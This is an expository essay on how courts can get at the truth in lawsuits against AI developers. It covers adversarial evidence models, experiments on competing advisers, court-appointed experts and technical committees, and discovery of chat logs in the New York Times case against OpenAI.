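Advocates present the evidence that suits them best, so the court sees the extremes. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two ways of estimating a quantity. A party-led court uses each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while an idealised neutral investigator takes the mean of a sample. The paper finds that neither method is always better.

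Whether competition brings out the truth depends heavily on how the evidence is spread between its extremes. Suppose five tests of a chatbot each estimate the number of harmful answers per million conversations. The developer shows the court the lowest estimate, the plaintiff shows the highest, and the court takes the midpoint.

| Evidence | Five test results | Mean | Midpoint of the extremes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
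| Symmetric | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Skewed | 10, 10, 15, 15, 100 | 30 | 55 |

If the evidence is symmetric, the court loses nothing by seeing only the lowest and highest results, and the midpoint between them can be a better estimate than the mean of all the results. For ten results that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the midpoint's typical error is about 6 and the mean's is about 9. The midpoint is badly off when the evidence is skewed, and the error grows as the parties search harder and find more results. If results follow an exponential distribution (many small values and a few very large ones) with a mean of 30, the midpoint averages about 45 with ten results and about 78 with a hundred. Harm from AI may well be skewed like this, with many harmless conversations and a few disastrous ones.

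Experts also present interpretations of the evidence, such as a model of what would have happened without the update. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a court that must choose between two such models and cannot perfectly tell which fits the evidence better. A more extreme model is less likely to win but gains its party more if it wins. The paper finds that the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely, more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing the models, or as evidence accumulates.

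Lawyers have traditionally relied on cross-examination to deal with exaggeration and concealment. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi quote both this and his less famous warning that a lawyer can use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood". They use an invented malpractice case to show how that could happen.

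A patient sues over a complication after treatment. Poor care is the more likely cause, but some patients have a pre-existing condition that would explain the harm. Half of all patients have an old medical record that shows whether they have the condition, and they disclose it only if it helps their case. The defence can look for the record and, if it exists, finds it 70% of the time. Without cross-examination, the patient wins 88% of these cases and the court decides 21% of them wrongly.

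Now the defence may question a patient who has produced no record. Its questions always make a patient who is hiding a record look bad, but they also do this to 26% of patients who have no record to hide. At first the error rate stays the same, because the court makes fewer mistakes in patients' favour but just as many more against them. But the defence soon stops paying for a search, because it no longer needs one. More of the patients who produce no record are then hiding one, so the court becomes more suspicious of all of them. Harsher questioning then works, even though it makes 92% of patients who have no record look like liars. In the end the patient wins only 37% of cases, and the court gets 33% of cases wrong.

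The patient's own lawyer can repair some of the damage by questioning her again (re-examination) to bring out innocent explanations. According to Fluet and Lanzi, this gives the judge more information but doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions than having no cross-examination at all. The result depends on how well the questioning as a whole catches people who conceal evidence without discrediting those who don't. A chatbot user could face the same difficulty if she produces only part of her chat history. She may be hiding the rest, or she may have deleted it long before she thought of suing.

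### Do the conditions hold for an AI developer?

The results in which competition brings out the truth depend on the parties having opposed interests, equal access to the evidence and roughly comparable resources, and on someone being able to check their statements. Disputes with AI developers meet these conditions unevenly.

The parties to a damages suit have opposed interests in the verdict, since the developer pays whatever the plaintiff wins. But they may still agree to keep evidence secret. A plaintiff who has found an embarrassing document can often get a better settlement by promising to keep it quiet, and later plaintiffs then have to find it themselves. When a developer files a safety report with a regulator, there may be no opposing party.

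Equal access to evidence is the condition that fails most clearly. Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge reaches the truth because the side that stands to lose can produce the missing results. A user may have a copy of her conversations, but the developer holds most of the other evidence. She cannot point out that a test result is missing if she has never heard of the test.

Some claims are easier to check than others. Another evaluator can check a test score by rerunning the test, if the developer still has the model and grants access. An assurance that a model will behave well in untried situations is nearly impossible to check, even when the developer sincerely believes it.

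Unequal resources affect which evidence each side can find. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that party-led criminal procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost than judge-led procedure. But judge-led procedure may still be better, because the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation.

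Under the midpoint rule, a developer that can afford more tests than the plaintiff could skew the court's estimate in its favor. Suppose test results are spread evenly between 0 and 100 harmful answers, so that the fair estimate is 50. On average, a developer that can afford 49 tests will get a lowest result of about 2, and a plaintiff who can afford four will get a highest result of about 80. The midpoint is then 41, although neither side has lied and the court has treated them equally. A state attorney general could afford many more tests than a bereaved family, so the problem is smaller in a case like California's.

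### Two reporters and a maths problem

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested competition using problems whose answers they knew. They gave maths problems from the SAT, the American college admissions test, to 324 adults enrolled in undergraduate classes. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Participants gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

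Some participants worked alone. For the others, the experimenters picked two participants before each problem, showed them the correct answer and let them report either answer to the group. One reporter earned 50 cents for every participant who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every one who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentive. Everyone knew that the reporters were opponents, but the group didn't know which one gained from right answers.

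The experimenters then varied the rules. Sometimes they penalized reporters for every lie. Sometimes they checked the reports, either always or with a 50% chance, and silently replaced any false one with the truth. In other rounds, each reporter could give reasons and answer the other's, up to three times each, and participants read the transcript before they chose.

In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), the same researchers, Boudreau and McCubbins, separated easy problems from hard ones, defined as those that fewer than half of the people working alone got right. The table combines their estimates. Accuracy gains are in percentage points over working alone, and earnings are in cents per problem.

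| Rules | Gain in accuracy | Earnings, easy problems | Earnings, hard problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Working alone | – | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed reporters | 14 | 25 | 13 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 51 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 56 | 53 | 40 |
| 50% chance of checking | 23 | 50 | −9 |
| 50% chance of checking, $1 fine if caught | 46 | 35 | 43 |
| Certain checking | 54 | 45 | 38 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | 44 | 45 | 12 |
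| Exchange of reasons, $1 each time | 43 | 41 | 12 |

(One estimate exceeds the 50-cent maximum because these figures come from a statistical model.)

Competition alone did little. The 14-point gain is not quite statistically significant, and it came from the rounds in which both reporters told the truth. Participants apparently assumed that matching reports were right. Such reports nearly always were, because both reporters lied about the same problem only twice. But trusting matching reports works only if the reporter who profits from mistakes sometimes tells the truth anyway, and a court can hardly count on that.

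Penalties worked much better, and small ones did nearly as well as large ones. A reporter could earn up to $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11, yet a $1 penalty made lies much rarer. A 50% chance of checking with no fine did not make reporters noticeably more honest, since they had nothing to lose by lying.

Most of these gains show that people can use the truth when they are given it. When checking was certain, participants always received two correct answers and only had to believe them. The rounds with an exchange of reasons were the real test of whether participants could judge between opponents, because one reporter always told the truth and the other always lied. The gain of more than 40 points in those rounds is impressive.

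Reading the reasons helped mostly on the easy problems. On the hard ones, participants who read them earned 12 cents, about the same as those who saw only the two answers, which means that right answers outnumbered wrong ones by just 24 percentage points. A reader needs some algebra to tell which reporter has made an algebra mistake. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most participants couldn't follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the exchange turned into each reporter accusing the other of lying.

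They also conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap between participants with high and low SAT maths scores. Their figures only weakly support this. Among people working alone, the stronger group earned 16 cents per problem and the weaker group 9. When reasons were free, they earned 34 and 27. Both groups gained 18 cents, so the gap was still 7 cents. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but only because the estimate was less precise.

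### One interested adviser or two?

Boudreau and McCubbins compared two reporters with none, but an overseer who already has the developer's account needs to know whether adding an opponent helps. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, compared one reporter with two in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Trento.

In each round, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender, who always wanted the guess to be "positive", saw the number and sent a report. In half of the experiment, a second sender, who always wanted "negative", did the same. Senders could lie, but a bigger lie cost more, and a lie of 96 would have cost them everything they stood to gain from the guess.

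A perfectly shrewd decision-maker could have learned the truth from one sender by refusing to guess "positive" unless the sender reported at least 96. Exaggerating that much would have been worthwhile for the sender only if the number was positive.

Real decision-makers were right 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two, and competition did not significantly raise their earnings. They were right 95% of the time when the two reports pointed the same way, but only 49% of the time when the reports conflicted. That is about as good as tossing a coin, as Brewer predicted for a non-expert faced with two well-matched experts. Competition also more than doubled the total amount that senders spent on lying.

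The Italian and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Italian senders could report only a number, and Boudreau and McCubbins also found little benefit when their reporters could give only an answer. The large improvement came when reporters gave reasons that participants could follow. Competition may bring out the truth only when the judge can partly check the arguments. Neither experiment tested whether experts with weeks to prepare could make a hard problem easy enough for a judge to do that.

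Other experiments with two senders have had mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues review two in which a second sender did not improve decisions, and one with a more complex question in which a second sender brought out more information. They also describe an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which competition for customers led sellers to lie more often and made buyers more credulous. Each seller was describing their own product, as AI developers do when they compete for users, so none had a reason to correct what another said.

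### Do people read silence as bad news?

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested unravelling in an experiment. One participant knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. Another guessed the number, and the first earned more if the guess was high. If unravelling worked, everyone except those with the lowest number would reveal it. Instead, participants revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, which paid off because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Guessers did not learn to be more suspicious without repeated feedback.

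Overseers rarely get such feedback, since nobody tells them later what a silent developer was hiding. Competition may help. In a similar experiment by Sheth (2021), which Albertazzi and colleagues also describe, senders revealed more when they competed, and the people relying on them did better, although some information stayed hidden. The senders could not lie, so the finding applies better to test results and logs than to developers' assurances.

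### Who should lead the search?

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared party-led and judge-led procedure in an experiment published in 2000. In the party-led version, the two parties presented the facts and the judge stayed passive until the decision. In the judge-led version, the judge controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome. The party who deserved to lose knew a hidden fact that would discredit his case.

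When only one party knew about a fact, the judge-led procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. The party-led procedure did better when the opponent had a clue about the fact. Such an opponent knows what to ask and has a strong reason to keep asking.

A family suing an AI developer will often start with no hint of what the developer knows, because the relevant tests and memos are internal. On this evidence, questioning led by a judge or regulator would bring out the truth better at that stage than questioning led by the parties. A leaked memo or a former employee's account could shift the advantage to the party-led procedure, even if the family still lacked the underlying documents.

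In some rounds, the judge had to decide without the decisive fact because nobody had uncovered it. Shin's theory predicts that party-led judges will do better in these rounds, because they can ask which side was more likely to have evidence and count that side's silence against it. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that judges did not reason this way and that judge-led decisions were more accurate. Party-led judges were also more likely to split the money equally between the two sides, which would benefit a developer that deserved to lose outright.

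## Do court-appointed experts help?

A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint one of her own. Froeb and colleagues say this is probably the most commonly proposed reform of party-led justice in the United States. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued for it in a 2002 price-fixing case that Sidak (2013) discusses in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. Posner wrote that jurors may not fully understand a neutral expert, but they will know that he "has no axe to grind" and can take part of his testimony on faith.

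Posner argues that a neutral expert has no motive to exaggerate. But that expert knows no more than the judge about tests the developer has not disclosed, and the judge must pick one person and decide how far to trust him.

### How a judge appoints an expert

Federal judges make these appointments under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Suppose the judge in the chatbot suit wants a neutral opinion on whether the update caused the harm. She first asks the parties for any reasons not to appoint an expert, and she may invite them to suggest names. She can choose one of their candidates or someone else, if that person agrees to serve. She then explains the expert's duties in writing or at a conference the parties can attend.

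The expert reports his findings to both sides. Each side may question him under oath in a deposition before the trial. The judge or either party may call him as a witness. Both sides can cross-examine him, even the one that called him, and both can still bring their own experts. The judge decides whether the jury learns that the court appointed him.

In most civil cases, the parties pay the court-appointed expert in shares set by the judge, who can charge the cost to the loser at the end. Public money covers the expert only in criminal cases and in disputes over compensation for land the government takes.

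Trade secrets complicate this openness. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) describes a case in which the expert needed a list of a product's secret ingredients. The judge and the parties arranged for the defendant's representative to give the expert the list and discuss nothing else with him. A court could do something similar with a chatbot's training data, but the plaintiff cannot challenge what only the developer and the expert have seen. Cecil and Willging also found that some judges had allowed private contact merely because it was convenient.

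### Advisers, masters and committees

Courts also use other neutral specialists, whose powers differ from those of a Rule 706 expert.

| Role | Task | Can the parties question them? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 706 expert | Gives an opinion as evidence | Yes, before and during the trial |
| Technical adviser | Explains the subject to the judge | Usually not |
| Special master | Handles part of the case, such as a damages calculation, and recommends findings | They can object to the findings |
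| Technical committee | Monitors whether a company obeys a court order | Not in court, in the Google case |

Hess (2001), in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, worries about frequent use of technical advisers. No federal rule governs their appointment, and appeals courts overturn an appointment only if the judge abused her discretion. An adviser who misunderstands how language models work could pass the mistake on to the judge in a conversation that neither party hears. Hess also points out that the US Constitution gives judicial power to judges, so a judge who lets any outside specialist decide the case for her oversteps her authority.

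A technical committee starts work after the court has ruled. The 2002 judgment that settled the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software specialists, who could inspect the company's source code at Microsoft's expense. The judgment in the government's search monopoly case against Google provides for a similar committee of five. Google must share some search data with competitors. The committee helps to set the privacy and security conditions for sharing it and investigates complaints.

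Judge Amit Mehta appointed Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd as the first three members of the Google search remedies committee in January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They then chose a Yale professor, Dirk Bergemann, and a technology executive, CJ Saretto. Mehta has approved both, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

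The committee's first months show how slowly neutral specialists can get access, even with a court order. Mehta expected setup to take one of the judgment's six years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the first three members could not start until 30 March because the parties were still negotiating terms of service, confidentiality and legal protection. Google sent its first draft of an agreement on access to source code and algorithms in mid-April, and nobody had signed it by 4 May. The committee had asked a month earlier to interview a Google employee about security, and Google had not yet named that person. Google responded much faster to a demand for documents about its licensing agreements, producing the first of them within four days.

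These are the plaintiffs' complaints, and Google has its own. In June, May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026) reported that Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since argued that the government's proposed measures go beyond the court's order. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

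### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Cecil and Willging's study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, is the main source on how judges use Rule 706. They surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert, and just over half of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a second question thought court-appointed experts could help in at least some cases.

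Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and the judges could give more than one reason. Fifty said that few cases needed a court-appointed expert, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system. One said that a lawyer who fails to explain the basis for a case has only himself to blame. Fourteen judges mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert, and the same number mentioned payment. Thirteen said that judges often notice the need too late, and 11 said that many judges don't know the procedure.

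Realizing late that the court needs its own expert is a particular problem in jury trials. A judge sitting alone can pause a trial for weeks while an expert prepares, but she can hardly send a jury home and ask it to come back. The parties seldom suggest an appointment earlier. The judge was the first to suggest one in 54 of the 61 cases for which Cecil and Willging had this information.

The survey began in 1988, so its percentages may be out of date, but appointments seem to have stayed rare. By March 2013, Sidak could find only a handful of cases with a publicly reported neutral economist.

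Cecil and Willging describe several appointments that made up for one side's lack of money or access. In 13 of the 45 cases described by judges who had made a single appointment, at least one party had offered no expert, typically because it could not afford one. A bereaved family suing an AI developer could easily be in that position. But if the family also cannot pay its share of the court-appointed expert's fee, the developer may have to pay all of it, and its lawyers will probably object.

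In another case, opponents of a planned school for children with disabilities argued that the site lay on a seismic fault. Eminent experts on both sides contradicted each other. The judge could have ruled against the opponents for failing to prove their claim, but he thought this unfair because the defendants had refused to allow tests that might have settled the matter. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction.

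Besides offering a third opinion, the expert told the judge which tests to order. The order closed the access gap and revealed hidden facts. In the chatbot suit, an expert could similarly recommend running the old and new versions on the same conversations, if the developer still has both.

Judges can also influence a case by threatening to appoint an expert. About a third of those who had made one appointment said they had used the threat to encourage a settlement. A judge who had never appointed anyone said that raising the possibility led lawyers to settle or to tone down their expert's position. A party's expert has less to gain from exaggerating if a neutral specialist may check the work, but most judges never appoint one, so lawyers have little reason to fear the threat.

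### Courts follow their experts, but are the experts right?

Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue was resolved in line with the appointed expert's view. The judges said it was in 51 of 58 cases and was not in two. In the other five, the expert had only explained the issues or had been one influence among several. Court-appointed experts therefore seem to have great influence, although 21 of the 51 judges added that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the main one.

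Judges tend to appoint experts when the parties have offered no credible evidence or when their experts are equally convincing. In either situation, almost any competent opinion would decide the issue. The same expert might have had much less influence in an ordinary case.

The figures also measure agreement, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose a court follows its expert on a yes-or-no question 88% of the time, whether or not the expert is right. If the expert is right in 90% of cases, the court will be right in about 80%. If the expert is right in only 60%, the court will be right in about 58%. A survey would find the same agreement rate in both situations. Even 58% would be an improvement if the court's alternative were to toss Brewer's coin between two well-matched opponents.

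Juries seem to defer to appointed experts too. Cecil and Willging learned of 12 jury cases, and in nine the appointed expert appeared to dominate. In one, a doctor examined many workers who blamed their injuries on their working conditions. The jury followed the doctor's finding on every worker, sometimes for the plaintiff and sometimes for the defendant. In a series of asbestos trials, juries agreed with the court's expert in 13 of 16 cases.

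By contrast, jurors in a mock-jury experiment by Nancy Brekke and colleagues (1991), which Cecil and Willging cite, gave no more weight to a court-appointed expert than to one hired by a party. Both findings can be true, because researchers can give every mock jury the same evidence and change only who chose the expert, whereas real judges appoint experts in cases where the parties' own experts have already failed. The experiment suggests that a court appointment alone may impress jurors less than lawyers fear. To learn whether jurors use neutral experts well, researchers would also have to vary whether the expert is right, as Levett and Kovera did with the quality of party experts' research.

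### The breast-implant panels

The litigation over silicone breast implants is closer to a test of accuracy. In the 1990s thousands of women claimed that their implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating the federal lawsuits, appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. About two years later the panel reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones used scientists as technical advisers and excluded the plaintiffs' evidence of causation.

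An Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the research separately and reached much the same conclusion in 1999. Their agreement is evidence that the panel was right, but weaker evidence than new data would have provided, because both groups relied largely on the same published studies.

The Federal Judicial Center later evaluated the two projects, mainly by interviewing participants. The judges found the scientists helpful, but the work took longer and cost more than expected. The agreement with the Institute of Medicine is better evidence of accuracy than these interviews are.

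One panel can spare hundreds of courts from each hearing the same dispute, but it also spreads any mistake to all of them. Suppose experts are right 80% of the time and courts always follow them. If a hundred similar lawsuits each use a different expert, and the experts err independently, about 20 will probably be decided wrongly. If all hundred rely on one expert, there is a 20% chance that every one will be. The average accuracy is the same, but when the courts share an expert, none reaches a different answer that might alert the others to a mistake.

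### Sidak's case for neutral economists

Sidak argues that a neutral economist can help the judge decide which of the parties' experts to admit, help jurors understand why those experts disagree, and encourage the parties to settle. He thinks the benefits would "surely exceed the costs". Posner, sitting as a trial judge, nominated Sidak as a neutral expert on damages in two patent cases, and he served in one of them, *Brandeis University v. East Side Ovens*.

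Neutral experts may be especially useful for calculating damages, where the parties' figures can be far apart. When the software company Oracle sued Google over code used in mobile phones, the damages estimates ranged from zero to $6.1 billion. Judge William Alsup appointed an independent economist because the estimates were so far apart and the calculation was unusually complex. An economist who has worked for neither company can check such estimates against sales, licences and prices.

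Sidak's account is a useful description of a neutral expert's job, but weak evidence that such experts improve verdicts. He headed an economics consultancy, so he had an interest in persuading courts to hire more experts like him. Froeb and colleagues' model does not settle the question either, because its neutral benchmark is a court that can already find the best interpretation of the evidence.

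### Letting the experts question each other

Concurrent evidence, which Australian courts developed and lawyers often call hot-tubbing, keeps the parties' experts but changes how they testify. The experts usually meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then testify together, with the judge taking them through the disputed points one at a time. They can respond to and question each other before the lawyers ask their questions.

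Letting the parties' experts question each other directly could help catch errors that a lawyer would not notice. If the developer's expert claims that an evaluation covered long conversations, the plaintiff's expert can immediately ask how many there were and how the graders scored them. The judge may still be unable to assess the answer. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, exchanges of reasons helped participants much more with easy maths problems than with hard ones.

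Evaluations of concurrent evidence have been encouraging, but they measured participants' satisfaction, and none compared decisions with answers known to be correct. In a study published in 2005 by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, most tribunal members thought the method improved the evidence and helped them decide. In England, a pilot in Manchester and a 2016 review for the Civil Justice Council also relied on the views of judges, lawyers and experts, who mostly liked the procedure and often thought it saved time.

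### Is anyone neutral?

One judge told Cecil and Willging that "in most fields, there is no neutral." An expert with no financial interest may still belong to a school of thought. In the chatbot suit, a specialist who trusts standard safety tests might conclude that clean results clear the update. Another, who expects such tests to miss rare failures, might give the same results little weight. If the judge appoints either one, the jury could mistake that specialist's view for the settled view of the field.

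A panel would help if its members made their mistakes independently. Three such experts, each right 80% of the time, would reach a correct majority in about 90% of cases. But if all three learned from the same teacher and make the same mistakes, the extra votes add nothing, as with Goldman's followers.

Cross-examination should expose an appointed expert's undisclosed allegiance to one school of thought, yet no judge in the 1993 study described an appointed expert as even slightly unsettled by cross-examination. Some of these experts may have been excellent, but some lawyers may also have lacked the knowledge to challenge them. That possibility is a reason for the parties to keep their own experts.

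To limit deference to a court-appointed expert, some judges would hide from the jury that the court appointed him, and two told jurors not to give the expert extra weight. Neither method helps when a judge decides the case without a jury. Three judges asked the expert for a preliminary report, then let him revise it after he read the reports from the parties' experts. This gives the court an opinion that the parties have not yet influenced, and any later changes show where their arguments persuaded him.

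A judge appoints an expert in order to defer to them to some extent. If she gave the expert's opinion no more weight than her own first guess, the appointment would waste the parties' money. She should defer more on technical questions, such as whether the update changed the model's behaviour, than on legal ones, such as whether the change made the product defective.

A judge also needs some knowledge to choose the right expert. Many judges in the 1993 study found experts through personal and professional contacts, which is quick but tends to favor people from the judge's own circle. The Court Appointed Scientific Experts project, which Hess describes, offered judges lists of qualified scientists who were willing to serve. Posner suggested in 1994 that the two parties' experts jointly name a third. They know the field better than the judge, and each has a reason to reject a candidate who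 favors the other side. This method works less well if both experts share an assumption that needs questioning, or if they cannot agree on anyone.

### Finding a neutral AI expert

Independent AI experts are hard to find because many specialists have worked for developers or taken their funding, and academic researchers may depend on developers for access to models. Experts who specialise in finding weaknesses in models are more independent, but can look hostile to developers.

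In *Andersen v. Stability*, a copyright suit by artists against developers of AI image generators, the developers objected to one of the artists' experts, the computer scientist Ben Zhao, because of his alleged focus on "tools that sabotage Defendants' models". They mentioned another researcher, Emily Wenger, to show that qualified alternatives existed. The judge then asked whether she could serve instead, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Magistrate Judge Cisneros asks parties in Andersen v. Stability* (2025). Wenger is Zhao's former student, and although she may disagree with him on many things, a court choosing a neutral panel would not want to treat the two as fully independent of each other. The dispute concerned one party's expert, and a neutral appointment would probably give both sides even more to object to.

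Strict rules on conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. Members of the Google committee may not work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards, unless the court allows it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed jointly with Google in August, proposes a list of competitors that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI. The ban removes the temptation to please a future employer, but AI specialists who serve must give up many of the best jobs in the field.

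Good pay could make up for some of that. In the Google case, the money comes from Google. This carries some of the same risks as letting a company pay its own auditor, although the court and the plaintiffs have a say in how the committee works. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, mentions reports that Google pressed for lower pay and part-time roles.

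In two AI cases, courts have appointed special masters for work that does not require an opinion on whether a model is safe. A New York judge appointed one in a music-industry copyright suit because disputes over electronic records were taking too much of the court's time (Mealey's, *Special Master Appointed In Music Industry AI Copyright Suit*, 2024). In the authors' copyright settlement with Anthropic, the court appointed one in November 2025 to deal with disputes between claimants, such as whether a publisher whose contract has expired should share the money (Scrivener's Error, 2026). In a student note, Chang urges judges to use special masters as neutral experts in class actions over generative AI, where the technology is hard for outsiders to understand.

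Judges can at least prepare better questions. The 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center distributes to federal judges, has a new chapter on AI. In that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) write that judges do not need to know how to code but do need to know what to ask. They suggest asking whether the developers designed the system for the use in dispute, what data they trained and tested it on, and whether it still works as intended in new conditions.

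Such questions could help a judge define a neutral expert's task. In the chatbot suit, the judge could ask how often each version encourages a user's delusions in conversations of a given length, and how uncertain those estimates are. Asking whether the update is "safe" would leave the expert to choose the standard as well as apply it.

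## What can discovery get out of an AI developer?

A neutral expert can interpret only the evidence that reaches the court, and most of the evidence about an AI system is on the developer's computers. In American civil cases, the main way to get it is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. Discovery works even against an unwilling developer, as long as the other side knows roughly what to ask for and can persuade a judge that the answer is worth the cost.

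### From preservation to expert reports

| Step | What it provides | Gap it helps to close |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Relevant files and models survive | None yet, but it stops the information and access gaps from becoming permanent |
| Document requests | Memos, test results, chat logs | Information |
| Depositions | Employees' answers under oath | Information |
| Inspection | Time with the code or data on a secured machine | Access |
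| Motion to compel | A court order if the developer refuses | Information and access |
| Expert reports | A specialist's findings and the data behind them | Expertise |

Once the developer in the chatbot suit can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve evidence and suspend routine deletion of anything relevant, which could include the old version of the model. The plaintiff then requests documents, such as every evaluation of the update. The developer can object that a request is irrelevant, that it would cost too much for what is at stake, or that the documents are privileged, meaning they are confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

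Depositions let the plaintiff's lawyers ask what the documents mean. But in a large company, each employee can truthfully reply that someone else would know. Federal rules therefore allow the plaintiff to name topics and make the company choose a witness to speak for it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang explains in *Opinion & Order Re* (2026) that the company must prepare this witness using information from its documents and staff, and that the witness's answers bind the company. If a well-prepared witness still says "I don't know", the court may hold the company to that answer at trial.

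The plaintiff's expert usually examines source code and training data on a computer that the developer has set up, often without an internet connection. Developers rarely hand over copies, which competitors would want. The court's protective order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. If the developer refuses access, the plaintiff can ask the judge to order the developer to provide it. A developer that disobeys the order may have to pay the other side's costs, and the judge can treat disputed facts as proved against it.

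Each side's experts then write reports that disclose their opinions and the data they relied on, so the other side's experts can check the work.

### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers and many authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. One dispute was over how often ChatGPT repeats an article word for word, which AI researchers call regurgitation. The best evidence was in the logs of users' conversations.

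The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step, with users' identifying details removed. OpenAI then objected to handing over the full sample. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own account, at most 0.006% of the conversations, or about 1,200, might support their claim. OpenAI proposed to search for relevant conversations itself and produce only those.

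Wang rejected the proposal, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order sufficiently protected users' privacy.

OpenAI was right that nearly all the conversations contained no copied articles, but those conversations still had to be counted to calculate how often copying occurred. OpenAI later used the sample to calculate that rate. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million.

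Privacy redactions also nearly ruined the evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang estimated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data unusable. Redacting names and places can remove much of what identifies a news story.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). The sets mattered because they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

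Experts on both sides also tried to make the models regurgitate. The results below come from OpenAI's account, which naturally favours OpenAI.

| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million real conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim copies |
| Prompts about 710 articles, producing 68,000 answers | OpenAI's expert | No copies |
| 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | 2.3% of the text on average |
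| 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Publishers' experts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of articles, and under 4.4% of the text of each on average |

The publishers' experts had a strong incentive to find more copying, but OpenAI reports that their searches of real conversations found rates no higher than its own expert did. That agreement is much better evidence that copying is rare than OpenAI's assurance in early 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug". The parties still disagree about what the numbers mean. A rate of 2.6% sounds small, but it would amount to about 157,000 of the Times's six million articles. Whether the court should count conversations or articles is a legal question, so more data cannot answer it.

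The sample may also be unrepresentative. In their July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and replaced about 10% of those chosen for the sample because of deletions and a processing error. Many of the lost conversations were ones that users had deleted or asked OpenAI not to keep. In June 2025, when Stein upheld an order to preserve such conversations, he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete them because they are infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)).

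If users deleted a third of all conversations, and these were ten times more likely than the rest to contain a copied article, the true rate would be 4.8 per million, four times the measured rate but still very low. This calculation does not address the publishers' separate complaint that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up their articles online to write its answer. A count of verbatim copies would miss an answer that paraphrased the articles.

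### What the developer said it could search

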